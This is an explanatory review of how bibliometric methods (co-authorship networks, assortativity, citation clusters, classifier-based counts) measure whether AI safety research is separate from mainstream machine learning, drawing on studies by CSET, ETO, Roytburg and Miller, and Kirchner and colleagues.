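# Co-authorship and citation evidence on the separation between AI safety and academic machine learning

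## The two communities and how their ties are measured

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues unintended goals, people misuse it, or humans lose control of it. Machine learning (ML), the set of methods behind nearly all current AI, is a far larger research field, centered on university departments, company research groups and three big annual conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Observers often describe safety researchers as a community separate from mainstream ML. The cultural part of that claim is hard to measure, but publication records show whether the two groups write papers together, cite each other and publish in the same places.

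The safety community developed largely outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research, which tries to make AI act in line with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Much of the work now happens at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where donations do the most good. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is also Transformer's main funder. Many researchers post their results on the forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum.

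The evidence that AI safety is separate from academic machine learning is mostly testimony. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote alignment off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what one feels toward a religious recruiter. Krueger also said that safety researchers outside academia explain their absence from ML venues by saying that they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write ML papers, and are too busy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024) that describes close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. None of these accounts measures the separation, and people who agree to be interviewed about insularity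 are not a random sample.

The two communities also overlap. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, in the academic mainstream. Company laboratories employ both safety researchers and ordinary ML researchers. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with safety mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Skipping journals in favour of preprints is common throughout ML, not only in safety research. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mapped the vocabulary of peer-reviewed safety papers and found clusters around safe reinforcement learning, supervised classification and robust training. It concluded that safety research is a natural extension of older engineering practice.

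A third group, AI ethics, studies present harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and lack of accountability, and has had its own conferences, FAccT and AIES, since 2018. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces safety to arguments about existential risk and ethics to a longer tradition of research on how algorithms affect society. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, noted that safety had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone. A safety paper that goes through conference review therefore usually appears among mainstream ML papers, while an ethics paper may well appear elsewhere. Safety's separation from AI ethics and its separation from mainstream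 ML therefore have to be assessed separately.

### Three kinds of tie

In a co-authorship network, each point is an author, and a line joins two authors who have written a paper together. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) preferred co-authorship to citation because, they argued, it shows collaboration most directly, whereas a citation is a noisy sign of how readers received a work. In *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post, a team of social science PhD students gave a similar reason, that co-authorship is easier to interpret because a citation may be praise or criticism.

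Co-authorship misses many ties, such as those between people who argue every week in a seminar or read each other closely for years without writing a paper together. It can also exaggerate ties, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 pairs, some of whom may never have spoken. The PhD students reduce this effect by giving each pair on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n−1), so that a pair on a ten-author paper counts a third as much as the pair on a two-author paper. The ten-author paper still adds fifteen times as much total weight to the network as the two-author paper does.

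In a citation network, each paper is a point, with an arrow to every paper it cites. A citation shows that researchers knew of a work and mentioned it, whether to build on it, to disagree with it, or because a reviewer asked. They need not have met the people who wrote it. Safety papers could cite mainstream ML heavily even if they were not cited in return, and a single figure for citations between the groups would hide this imbalance. Roytburg and Miller concede that their co-authorship data measure social and institutional separation, and that ideas may still pass between the communities where researchers do not write papers together.

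Sharing a venue is the weakest of the three ties. It shows that reviewers for the same conference accepted both kinds of paper and that the authors had a chance to meet. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, another LessWrong post, measures this tie by counting safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, where their share has risen steeply since 2019. But people can attend the same conference and ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence". The two sides either work in parallel without interacting, or divide the work so that one handles fairness and the other alignment, without anyone asking how the two fit together.

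The three ties (venue, co-authorship and citation) can give different results for the same paper. If six colleagues at an AI company publish an interpretability paper at ICML and cite mostly their own team, their work belongs to mainstream ML by venue but looks isolated by co-authorship and citation.

### Deciding what counts as a safety paper

Before researchers can count ties, they need a corpus, which is a set of papers chosen by some rule. Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing AI safety papers. *How we define AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, points out that the field has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading repositories.

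The term "alignment" is also ambiguous. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three aims that go by that name: that a system reliably does the task its users or developers want, which includes following instructions and not making things up; that deployed systems do not worsen undesirable social trends; and that future, highly capable systems do not pursue harmful goals of their own and escape human control. A corpus based on the first definition will include much ordinary ML and probably show little separation from it. A corpus based on the third will be much smaller and probably more closely connected.

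Researchers have used five main ways of drawing the line.

Roytburg and Miller wrote keyword lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. The safety list includes both "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction) and common ML terms such as "testing" and "validation". On 225 papers labelled by hand, the lists on their own identified 90.67% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%, respectively.

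Roytburg and Miller therefore gave a language model the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that survived the keywords, and it kept 6,442. Two annotators checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. That agreement is good, but it applies to a particular definition of safety. The model's instructions listed interpretability under safety and transparency under ethics, though many papers concern both. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also relies on a language model, and puts explainability and fairness in classes outside safety. ETO trained a classifier on its staff's annotations and counts explainability and bias as safety. This broad definition yields about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. It also changes who counts as part of the community. The leading producers in ETO's *AI safety*, a page of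 rankings for 2019 to 2024, are Carnegie Mellon, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whereas Transformer portrays a very different community of Bay Area nonprofits.

*What holds AI safety together* is based on 200 papers, which the students gathered from landmark works, forum posts and four expert reading lists. They avoided keyword searches because they feared these would distort the results in such a fragmented field. Commenters objected that the selection reflects what a few curators regard as canonical, and that adding just the papers on the websites of safety training programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another commenter noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200.

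**Citation clusters** are groups of papers that cite one another heavily. An algorithm forms the groups, and the researcher picks out those that concern safety. CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, used this method in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to study robustness, interpretability and reward learning. The method finds relevant work even when it uses different words, but the clusters do not match topics neatly, as CSET warns in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*.

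**Affiliation.** A study can also find safety papers by starting from a list of organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, after removing papers on other subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found a verified link to a safety organisation or funder on its list for only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text was available, so selecting papers by that list alone would have missed about three-quarters of them.

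The choice matters even for AI research in general, where definitions are less contested. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compared keyword search, subject labels, a trained classifier and research clusters, and the four methods picked out different publications. The problem is worse for a study of separation, because some rules create the gap being measured. Citation clusters are drawn so that papers cite each other more within a cluster than across clusters, so anyone who defines safety by clusters and then counts citations across the boundary will find a gap whether or not the fields are separate. Defining the communities by affiliation similarly biases co-authorship counts, because colleagues often write together. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly to avoid this kind of bias, since they could have found the relevant ones only by following links in the network they were studying.

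A study can also only measure how separate safety researchers are from the other groups in its corpus. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers and kept only those on safety or ethics. If a safety researcher wrote ten papers on optimisation with mainstream colleagues, all ten papers and those colleagues were excluded. Their network can therefore show how far safety authors are from ethics authors, but not how far they are from everybody else in ML. The 200-paper canon contains only safety papers, so it shows how connected the field is internally but not how separate it is from other research.

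### Homophily and its baseline

The simplest measure of separation is homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group. If 83 of every 100 co-author pairs are safety–safety or other–other, homophily is 83%. Whether that indicates a deep divide depends on how many same-group ties would arise if people chose co-authors without regard to group. When one group is much larger than the other, most ties would be same-group even then.

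A standard correction is the assortativity coefficient r, which Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defined in a form that comes to this:

r = (observed same-group share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The expected share is the sum of the squares of each group's share of all tie-ends. Every tie has two ends, so an author with 30 co-authors has 30 tie-ends. A group's share therefore depends on both its size and how much its members collaborate. An r of 0 means the groups mix as they would by chance, and an r of 1 means no ties cross between them. A negative r means ties between the groups are more common than expected by chance.

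Suppose safety authors hold 20% of the tie-ends and other authors hold 80%. If ties formed at random, the expected share of same-group ties would be 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. If the observed share is 83%, then r = (0.83 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.47. If each group instead holds half the tie-ends, the expected share is 50%, and the same 83% gives r = 0.66. The table adds a case where the split is more uneven, and a column for the share of safety authors' ties that go to other safety authors.

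| Safety authors' share of tie-ends | Same-group ties expected by chance | r if the observed share is 83% | Safety authors' ties that stay within safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.66 | 83% |
| 20% | 68% | 0.47 | 57.5% |
| 10% | 82% | 0.06 | 15% |

In the last row, 85% of safety authors' collaborations are with outsiders, yet the headline figure is still 83%. A raw percentage therefore means little without its baseline, and that includes the best-known number in this literature, the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller report for safety and ethics authors.

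A lower percentage can also mean a stronger divide. In one of Newman's examples, a table of sexual partnerships in San Francisco by race from a 1992 study, about 74% of partnerships join people of the same group, a smaller share than in the example above. But chance would produce only about 31% with four groups of unequal size, so r is 0.62.

Each value of r describes mixing by one set of labels, and a network can divide sharply by one set and hardly at all by another. *Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) therefore computed r for a single co-authorship network by academic affiliation, department, position and country of origin, for each year from 2001 to 2007. *What holds AI safety together*, a student paper, reports an r of 0.087 in its network of institutions, close to the value expected by chance. It interprets this as a sign that universities, companies and nonprofits work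 together, but the figure doesn't measure whether any of them work with mainstream ML. Because r is an average over the whole network, it can also hide local differences. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) presents five networks, each with 40 points, 160 ties and an r of exactly 0, whose local patterns differ widely. A safety community with an isolated core and a well-connected periphery could look moderately mixed throughout.

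### Paths, bridges and null models

The shortest path between two people is the smallest number of ties that leads from one to the other. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, but Ana and Chloe have never written together, then Ana and Chloe are two steps apart. Roytburg and Miller compare path lengths within safety, within ethics and between the two. They also use a weighted version that counts people as closer if they have written many papers together. Their averages leave out pairs that no path connects, which can make a fragmented network look more compact than it is. They also report the share of pairs within a given number of steps, which avoids this problem.

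Betweenness centrality uses the same paths to find the people who connect a network. For each pair of other people, we calculate the fraction of shortest paths between them that run through a given person, and that person's score is the sum of these fractions. For example, suppose two groups of five authors have no papers in common, and an eleventh author has written one paper with a member of the first group and another with a member of the second. Every path between the 25 cross-group pairs runs through the eleventh author, who therefore gets a very high score from only two papers. Such a person is called a bridge author. The score measures only their position in the network, so it can't show whether ideas passed between the groups.

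Researchers test these measures against null models, which are randomised versions of the network in which group membership has no effect on who is tied to whom. Roytburg and Miller use the two usual kinds, label shuffling and rewiring. Label shuffling keeps every tie and reassigns the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Rewiring keeps the labels and randomises the ties, while holding each author's number of ties fixed. The standard method for rewiring is the double edge swap, which *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) traces back to Petersen in 1891. The researcher picks two ties, say Ana–Ben and Chloe–Dev, and replaces them with Ana–Dev and Chloe–Ben, then repeats this many times, rejecting any swap that would tie someone to themselves or duplicate an existing tie. If the real network scores higher than nearly all of, say, 1,000 randomised ones, chance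 is unlikely to explain the score.

The two procedures have different baselines. Shuffling labels gives an expected same-group share that depends on head counts, while rewiring gives one that depends on tie-ends and is close to the expected share in Newman's formula. If safety authors are 20% of the people but have 35% of the tie-ends, the first baseline is about 68% and the second about 54.5%. Rewiring therefore takes account of prolific authors. *Testing Central Structure for Complex Networks* (2026) makes the same point about a related question, arguing that a network that stands out from its rewired copies has more of a centre than its well-connected members alone would give it.

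Co-authorship networks rather easily differ significantly from both null models. A paper with ten authors creates 45 ties among them, and random swaps scatter those ties, so the rewired copies contain nothing that resembles a paper. A related problem arises when the labels come from the papers themselves, as in Roytburg and Miller's study. Two people who write a safety paper together both take a safety score from it, so part of their similarity comes from the tie it is supposed to explain. Shuffling the labels removes that link from the randomised copies but not from the real network. A tiny p-value is therefore to be expected, and the size of the gap between the observed and randomised figures is more informative.

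Exceeding chance is a low bar, since researchers in every specialty work mostly with each other. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) gives an idea of what is normal within mainstream AI. It compares real citations among papers on natural language processing (NLP), ML and computer vision with those expected if authors picked their references at random from the corpus. In 2022 to 2024, each field cited itself about twice as often as chance: 1.99 times for NLP, 2.12 for vision and 2.26 for ML. NLP cited vision at only 0.06 times the chance rate. Vision cited ML slightly more than chance (1.12), while ML cited vision less (0.65). Vision is still considered part of the academic mainstream despite these figures. The ratios cannot be compared directly with safety's, because the highest possible ratio depends on a field's size. A field with 40% of the papers can cite itself at most 2.5 times as often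 as chance, while one with 4% could reach 25. A high ratio for a small field like safety would therefore not by itself show that it is more inward-looking than vision.

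## Citation maps of the safety literature

A citation map sorts a large body of papers into clusters based on their citations, with no topics set in advance. If safety research had developed separately from mainstream ML, we might expect it to form its own clusters. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya of CSET looked for such clusters in a 2022 brief, using a version of CSET's Map of Science from before August 2021.

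### How an algorithm draws the map

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, built their clusters from four merged publication databases. They kept the roughly 55 million articles that had at least one reference and one citation, and linked them through 1.4 billion citations. They then used the Leiden algorithm to search for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside a group minus the share expected by chance. Modularity is also the numerator of Newman's r, but r is calculated for groups the researcher supplies rather than groups selected to make modularity large.

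Suppose 20 papers divide into two equally active halves, and 40 of the 50 citations among them are between papers in the same half. Splitting the papers into these halves gives a modularity of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Keeping them together gives 1 − 1 = 0, because every citation would fall inside a single group whatever the pattern. The algorithm therefore splits them, even though a fifth of the citations connect the two halves.

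Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 settings for how finely the clustering algorithm splits the literature and chose the one whose average cluster size came closest to their target of several hundred papers. They dissolved clusters of fewer than 50 articles and moved each article to the remaining cluster it had the most links with. The finished map had 126,915 clusters and 104.9 million articles.

Clusters of this size are much narrower than a field. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked this with review articles, which survey a whole topic, and found that on average only about 24% of a review's references fell in the review's own cluster. Two papers in different clusters may well belong to the same field, and their authors may cite each other regularly. ETO's *Documentation* for a later version of the map adds that clusters can reflect a shared language or collegial connections as well as a shared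 topic.

### From 42 clusters to eight

Toner and Acharya started from three overviews of safety research: a DeepMind blog post, a list of topics from Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They settled on three areas. Robustness research aims to keep systems from failing on unusual or malicious inputs. Interpretability research aims to work out what happens inside a model. In reward learning, a system infers its goal from people instead of having a programmer specify it.

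Toner and Acharya then wrote lists of keywords, including specific terms such as "adversarial example", "interpretab*" and "inverse reinforcement learning", and a few general ones such as "AI alignment" and "superintelligence". They left out "distributional shift", a recognised safety problem, because researchers throughout ML use the phrase. In 42 clusters, at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were AI papers. They read 20 to 30 titles from each of these clusters and removed the clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster, and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

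Eight clusters with 15,197 papers remained. The table lists them, followed by a ninth that Toner and Acharya described separately.

| Area | Main content | Papers | Judged relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying ML systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making ML models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
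| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from human demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |
| Outside the eight | AI risk and the future of AI (cluster #54141) | 1,268 | 41% |

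The percentages have a margin of error of about ten points, and two clusters have two values each because the brief's main text and appendix disagree. The percentages imply a total of between 12,400 and 12,700 relevant papers in the eight clusters. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail, dominate the robustness clusters. In a well-known case, changes too small to see made an image classifier label a school bus an ostrich.

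The same map had nearly 2,000 clusters in which most papers were about AI, containing over 1.9 million papers in total. The papers in the eight safety clusters come to 0.8% of that total, and Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. They also warned that many relevant papers were probably in clusters mainly about something else.

### A separate literature on AI risk?

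Toner and Acharya also found cluster #54141, but they put it in an appendix because fewer than half of its papers counted as AI research, too few to meet their criterion. It contains philosophical writing on AI risk and superintelligence, some technical safety research, and papers on futurism and public perceptions of AI. Its most-cited work by far is Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The next most cited are *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988).

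The algorithm grouped *Concrete Problems* with the work of Kurzweil and Bostrom, where it looks out of place. Dario Amodei and his co-authors wrote it for AI researchers, to turn philosophical worries into technical problems they could work on.

By contrast, the most-cited papers in the eight technical clusters come from ML and robotics. In robustness, they are two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced adversarial examples, and in interpretability, a 2014 method for visualising what image networks respond to. In reward learning, they are a 2009 survey of robot learning from demonstration and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, from 2000 and 2004. This might mean that, by about 2020, the technical topics useful for safety were part of ordinary ML, while writing about AI risk had become a separate literature.

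Part of that picture comes from the search rules. Requiring at least half of a cluster's papers to be about AI rules out safety research outside AI, along with any cluster that mixes technical work with a lot of philosophy. The keywords also favor mainstream ML research, since "adversarial example", "imitation learning" and "explainab*" are common ML terms. Technical papers by members of the safety community could be in the eight clusters, in #54141, or scattered among clusters that used too few of the keywords. Toner and Acharya didn't try to identify who belonged to that community, so we can't tell from their brief.

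Working on a safety-relevant topic doesn't make someone a safety researcher. Toner and Acharya knew of people who studied reward learning because they worried about badly specified goals. But much of the work they found was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users, and they called reward learning an awkward fit for the label "AI safety". They also suggested that Europe's large output on interpretability may be partly due to the EU's 2016 privacy law, which some lawyers read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A researcher who works on explanations because the law may require them may never have heard of the AI safety community. The eight clusters therefore show that ML researchers worked on problems the safety community also cared about, but not whether the two groups cited each other.

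The risk literature may also be less separate than it looks. Toner and Acharya found #54141 by chance and did not search for similar clusters, and they estimated that 59% of its papers were not relevant to safety. They thought many of the papers citing Moravec did so for his paradox, that tasks easy for people are hard for computers and vice versa, which has little to do with risk. The algorithm also had to assign *Concrete Problems* to a single cluster. The paper covers several distinct problems, so its citations may be spread over many ML clusters. Roughly speaking, it could land in #54141 by having more links there than to any other single cluster, even if it had far more links to ML as a whole. Nobody would call robustness research three communities, but the algorithm split it into three clusters, all of which include work on adversarial examples.

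The clusters also changed over time. A major update to the map in August 2021, before the brief came out, changed the clusters that Toner and Acharya had studied, so they could list only the closest match for each. ETO rebuilt the map again in 2025, this time grouping papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citations. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, grouping by citation had sometimes put papers on very different subjects together, and the nearly 92,000 new clusters do not correspond one to one with the old ones.

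The clusters also depend partly on chance because the algorithm starts from a random seed. For the rebuilt map, ETO ran the algorithm five times and ignored citations between papers that landed in the same cluster in fewer than three runs. The new clusters are probably better for finding research on a topic, but they are worse evidence of separation. If AI risk formed its own cluster today, that might be because its authors use the same words rather than because they cite one another.

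The evidence shows only that, around 2020, large and well-cited bodies of ML research dealt with problems relevant to safety, and that technical AI papers were a minority in at least one cluster of writing about AI risk. The brief reports no citation counts between clusters, so the number of citations between that cluster and the ML research is unknown.

### Counting papers and citations

ETO has since replaced clusters with a classifier that labels each article separately, and has published figures for three overlapping periods. For 2017 to 2022, *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles, growth of 315%, and a 2% share of all AI research. Safety articles averaged 33 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. For 2018 to 2023, ETO reported about 45,000 safety articles, growth of 312%, and a share still about 2%. Safety articles in that period averaged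 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles.

The newest data, from ETO, cover 2019 to 2024 and include 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or roughly 10% of English-language AI research in the same years. That implies about two million AI articles, of which safety would be just under 3%. American output rose by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%.

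ETO's share is two to three times the one in the CSET brief, and different definitions could easily explain the gap. ETO's classifier can identify a relevant article wherever it appears, and ETO includes topics that the brief did not search for, such as bias and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The classifier also produces some false positives.

The average citation count of safety articles doesn't show whether the field is isolated, because it includes citations from other safety papers. The average is 28, nearly twice that of AI articles overall. In a completely closed field, the average number of citations received equals the average number of references to other papers in the field. Safety articles could therefore average 28 citations if each cited 28 others, which is not an unusual length for a reference list. The same average would also result if every citation came from outside.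 The actual share of outside citations must be somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the average.

A small share of papers also accounts for most of the citations. In ETO's 2019–2024 data, American safety articles averaged 48.1 citations, but 1,643 of them were among the most-cited tenth of safety articles worldwide and averaged 235.3. So about 14% of the American articles received about 68% of the citations. ETO's definition of safety includes adversarial robustness, explainability and bias, which are all popular subjects in mainstream ML. Highly cited papers on those subjects could raise the average even if hardly anyone outside safety cited work on topics such as loss of control.

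A narrower definition of AI safety gives a much lower average number of citations. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a large database of peer-reviewed literature, for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI" in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found 608 documents from 1995 to June 2025, with 3,971 citations in total, or about 6.5 each. This average is hard to compare with ETO's 28 because more than half of the documents date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and have had little time to collect citations, and because the two databases count citations differently. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that papers which call themselves AI safety are as widely cited as those in ETO's much broader category.

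In *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, an earlier baseline, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers on eleven topics from 1985 to 2019. They adjusted their Scopus queries until about 90% of the results they sampled were on topic. The number of papers rose markedly from 2015, mostly because of work on interpretability and explainable AI. Very few papers covered reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, or interruptibility, which is whether people can safely stop a system.

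The journals that published most of the technical papers in this corpus were *Expert Systems with Applications*, *IEEE Access* and *Neurocomputing*, and common keywords included "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems". The search by topic therefore brought in much applied computing that had little connection with the organisations that made up the safety community. It also missed some of those organisations' work because, as Juric and colleagues noted, a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only in preprints and blog posts.

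### Citations between safety and mainstream ML

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct count of the citations between safety papers and mainstream ML papers. Several studies contain part of what such a count would need.

*How Does Research Evolve?* and *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) both measure citation flows between broad subfields, such as ML and natural language processing, but don't separate out safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons* reports that most subfields became more open between 2000 and 2024. In the subfield it labels "AI", a measure of how strongly papers cite their own subfield fell from 2.0 to 0.4. If that is right, a gap around safety in the early 2010s would have been less unusual than the same gap today. But *How Does Research Evolve?*, which uses a different measure, still finds the subfields citing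 themselves at 2.1 to 2.7 times the chance rate.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability and general ML. A citation study would need such labels, but Silva and Oduro analysed the topics of the titles and abstracts and did not trace the references. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper in their corpus engaged with the other field, and 95.4% of the papers fell into the category they call disengagement. But the other field is AI ethics, and the scores describe how papers discuss it, not how many of its papers they cite.

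Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship between safety and ethics. Jha and colleagues describe the result as "citation homophily", which can give the impression that the study counted citations between safety and academic machine learning.

A direct study would have to report citations in each direction separately. Suppose safety papers make up 2% of a corpus and send 40% of their references to other safety papers and 60% to mainstream ML, while mainstream papers send only 0.5% of theirs to safety. Safety papers would then cite one another at 20 times the chance rate, which sounds extremely inward-looking, even though most of their references go to the mainstream. The real imbalance would be in the mainstream papers, which would cite safety at a quarter of the chance rate. This distinction matters especially in interpretability, where both groups work on much the same problem.

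Most of the data for such a study already exist. For every cluster on the current map, ETO records which other clusters cite it most and which it cites most. The underlying dataset is not public, because it contains licensed commercial records, but anyone can look up most of the information through the Map of Science. Someone would still have to decide which clusters count as safety, and a fair test would need a rule that doesn't depend on citations, such as a list of authors or organisations.

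## Forum posts and other work that publication databases miss

Many AI safety researchers post results on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong, personal blogs or their employers' websites, which most publication databases cover badly or not at all. The databases therefore miss much of what these researchers write. A co-authorship or citation network built from such a database can make the safety community look more or less separate from mainstream ML than it is, depending on what is missing.

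In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. OpenAlex, the open database they started from, listed no papers from Anthropic, so they collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. OpenAlex covers most of arXiv, the server where ML researchers post preprints, so it may have held some of Anthropic's papers without linking them to the company. The omission was serious because, with the missing papers added, Anthropic's work on safety and reliability had far more citations than that of any of the six universities.

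*AI Safety for Everyone* took most of its 383 papers from Web of Science and Scopus, which mainly index peer-reviewed work. It included only a few influential arXiv papers and no forum posts, though it called the two forums "central platforms" for some safety researchers. Its conclusion that safety research extends older engineering practice is therefore based mostly on academic publications, the part of safety research most likely to fit that conclusion.

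### An inventory of alignment writing

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, tried to collect all AI alignment research. They found 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 items from blogs and personal sites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports and papers outside arXiv, and 23 books. The arXiv papers made up about 12% of these 6,062 items. Because wiki entries are hardly equivalent to papers and many of the blog posts also appeared on the forum, Kirchner and colleagues analyzed only the arXiv papers and forum posts. Output on these two platforms grew from fewer than 20 items a year in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022.

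To look for subfields, Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model that converts a paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar lists for similar papers. Forum posts often lack an abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs instead. They then sorted the items into five groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that needs the number of groups in advance. They concede that their choice of number was partly subjective. They named each group based on its most prolific authors, then checked the name against the group's most common words.

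| Group | Subject | Items | Usual outlet | Most prolific authors (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv | Sergey Levine (55), Pieter Abbeel (34) |
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual groundwork | 988 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (154), Scott Garrabrant (95) |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv | Jacob Steinhardt (20), Dan Hendrycks (17) |
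| AI governance | Political, economic, military and ethical questions | 383 | Alignment Forum | Daniel Kokotajlo (21), Allan Dafoe (19) |
| Value alignment | Human preferences and how to make AI respect them | 670 | Alignment Forum | Stuart Armstrong (54), Steven Byrnes (32) |

The groups add up to 3,201 items, about 350 more than the two platforms supplied, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference.

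Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A database that covers only arXiv therefore misses much of the theory and keeps the work closest to mainstream ML. The four most prolific authors in agent alignment, Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, were all professors at Berkeley.

Kirchner and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the items. Forum posts and arXiv papers tended to fall in different areas, but with no sharp boundary. Some of the distance may be due to format, since the opening of a blog post reads differently from an abstract even on the same subject.

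Forum posts usually had one author and rarely more than a handful, while some arXiv papers had more than 60. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this is because the forum didn't let all its users add co-authors until 2019, quick posts don't suit large teams, and some papers list people who contributed little. Forum posts would add few ties to a co-authorship network even if a database indexed all of them, because a post with one author creates no ties. A single paper with 60 authors creates 1,770.

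### The fall in arXiv papers that wasn't real

In the initial data collected by Kirchner and colleagues, the number of alignment papers on arXiv dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that the apparent drop came from how they had collected the papers, not from researchers giving up on academic publishing, because they had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added newer papers by hand.

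To find alignment papers they had missed, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other arXiv papers that the 707 cited. They then ran it on every paper in arXiv's AI category and kept those that scored above 75%, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of alignment papers on arXiv grew as fast as the number of forum posts.

The correction was more than six times as large as the original list. Forum posts outnumbered arXiv papers three to one before it, but arXiv papers outnumbered forum posts by more than two to one afterward. So whether most alignment research appeared on the forum depends heavily on how far we trust the classifier.

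The classifier's accuracy was modest. Kirchner and colleagues report an AUC of 0.75, which means that it would score a random alignment paper above a random cited paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also rejected papers on quantum physics, but that is a much easier test. Even a small error rate matters when relevant papers are rare. If 1,000 of 50,000 papers concerned alignment and the classifier wrongly accepted 5% of the rest, it would let in 2,450 irrelevant papers. The fall after 2019 was probably an artefact, but the true size of the rise is uncertain.

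The modest score is also weak evidence against a deep divide. If alignment papers used distinctive language, the classifier should have separated them more easily from the work they cited. But papers mostly cite work on related subjects, and some of the 1,679 cited papers were probably alignment papers missing from the bibliography. Kirchner and colleagues don't report what share of the references went outside alignment.

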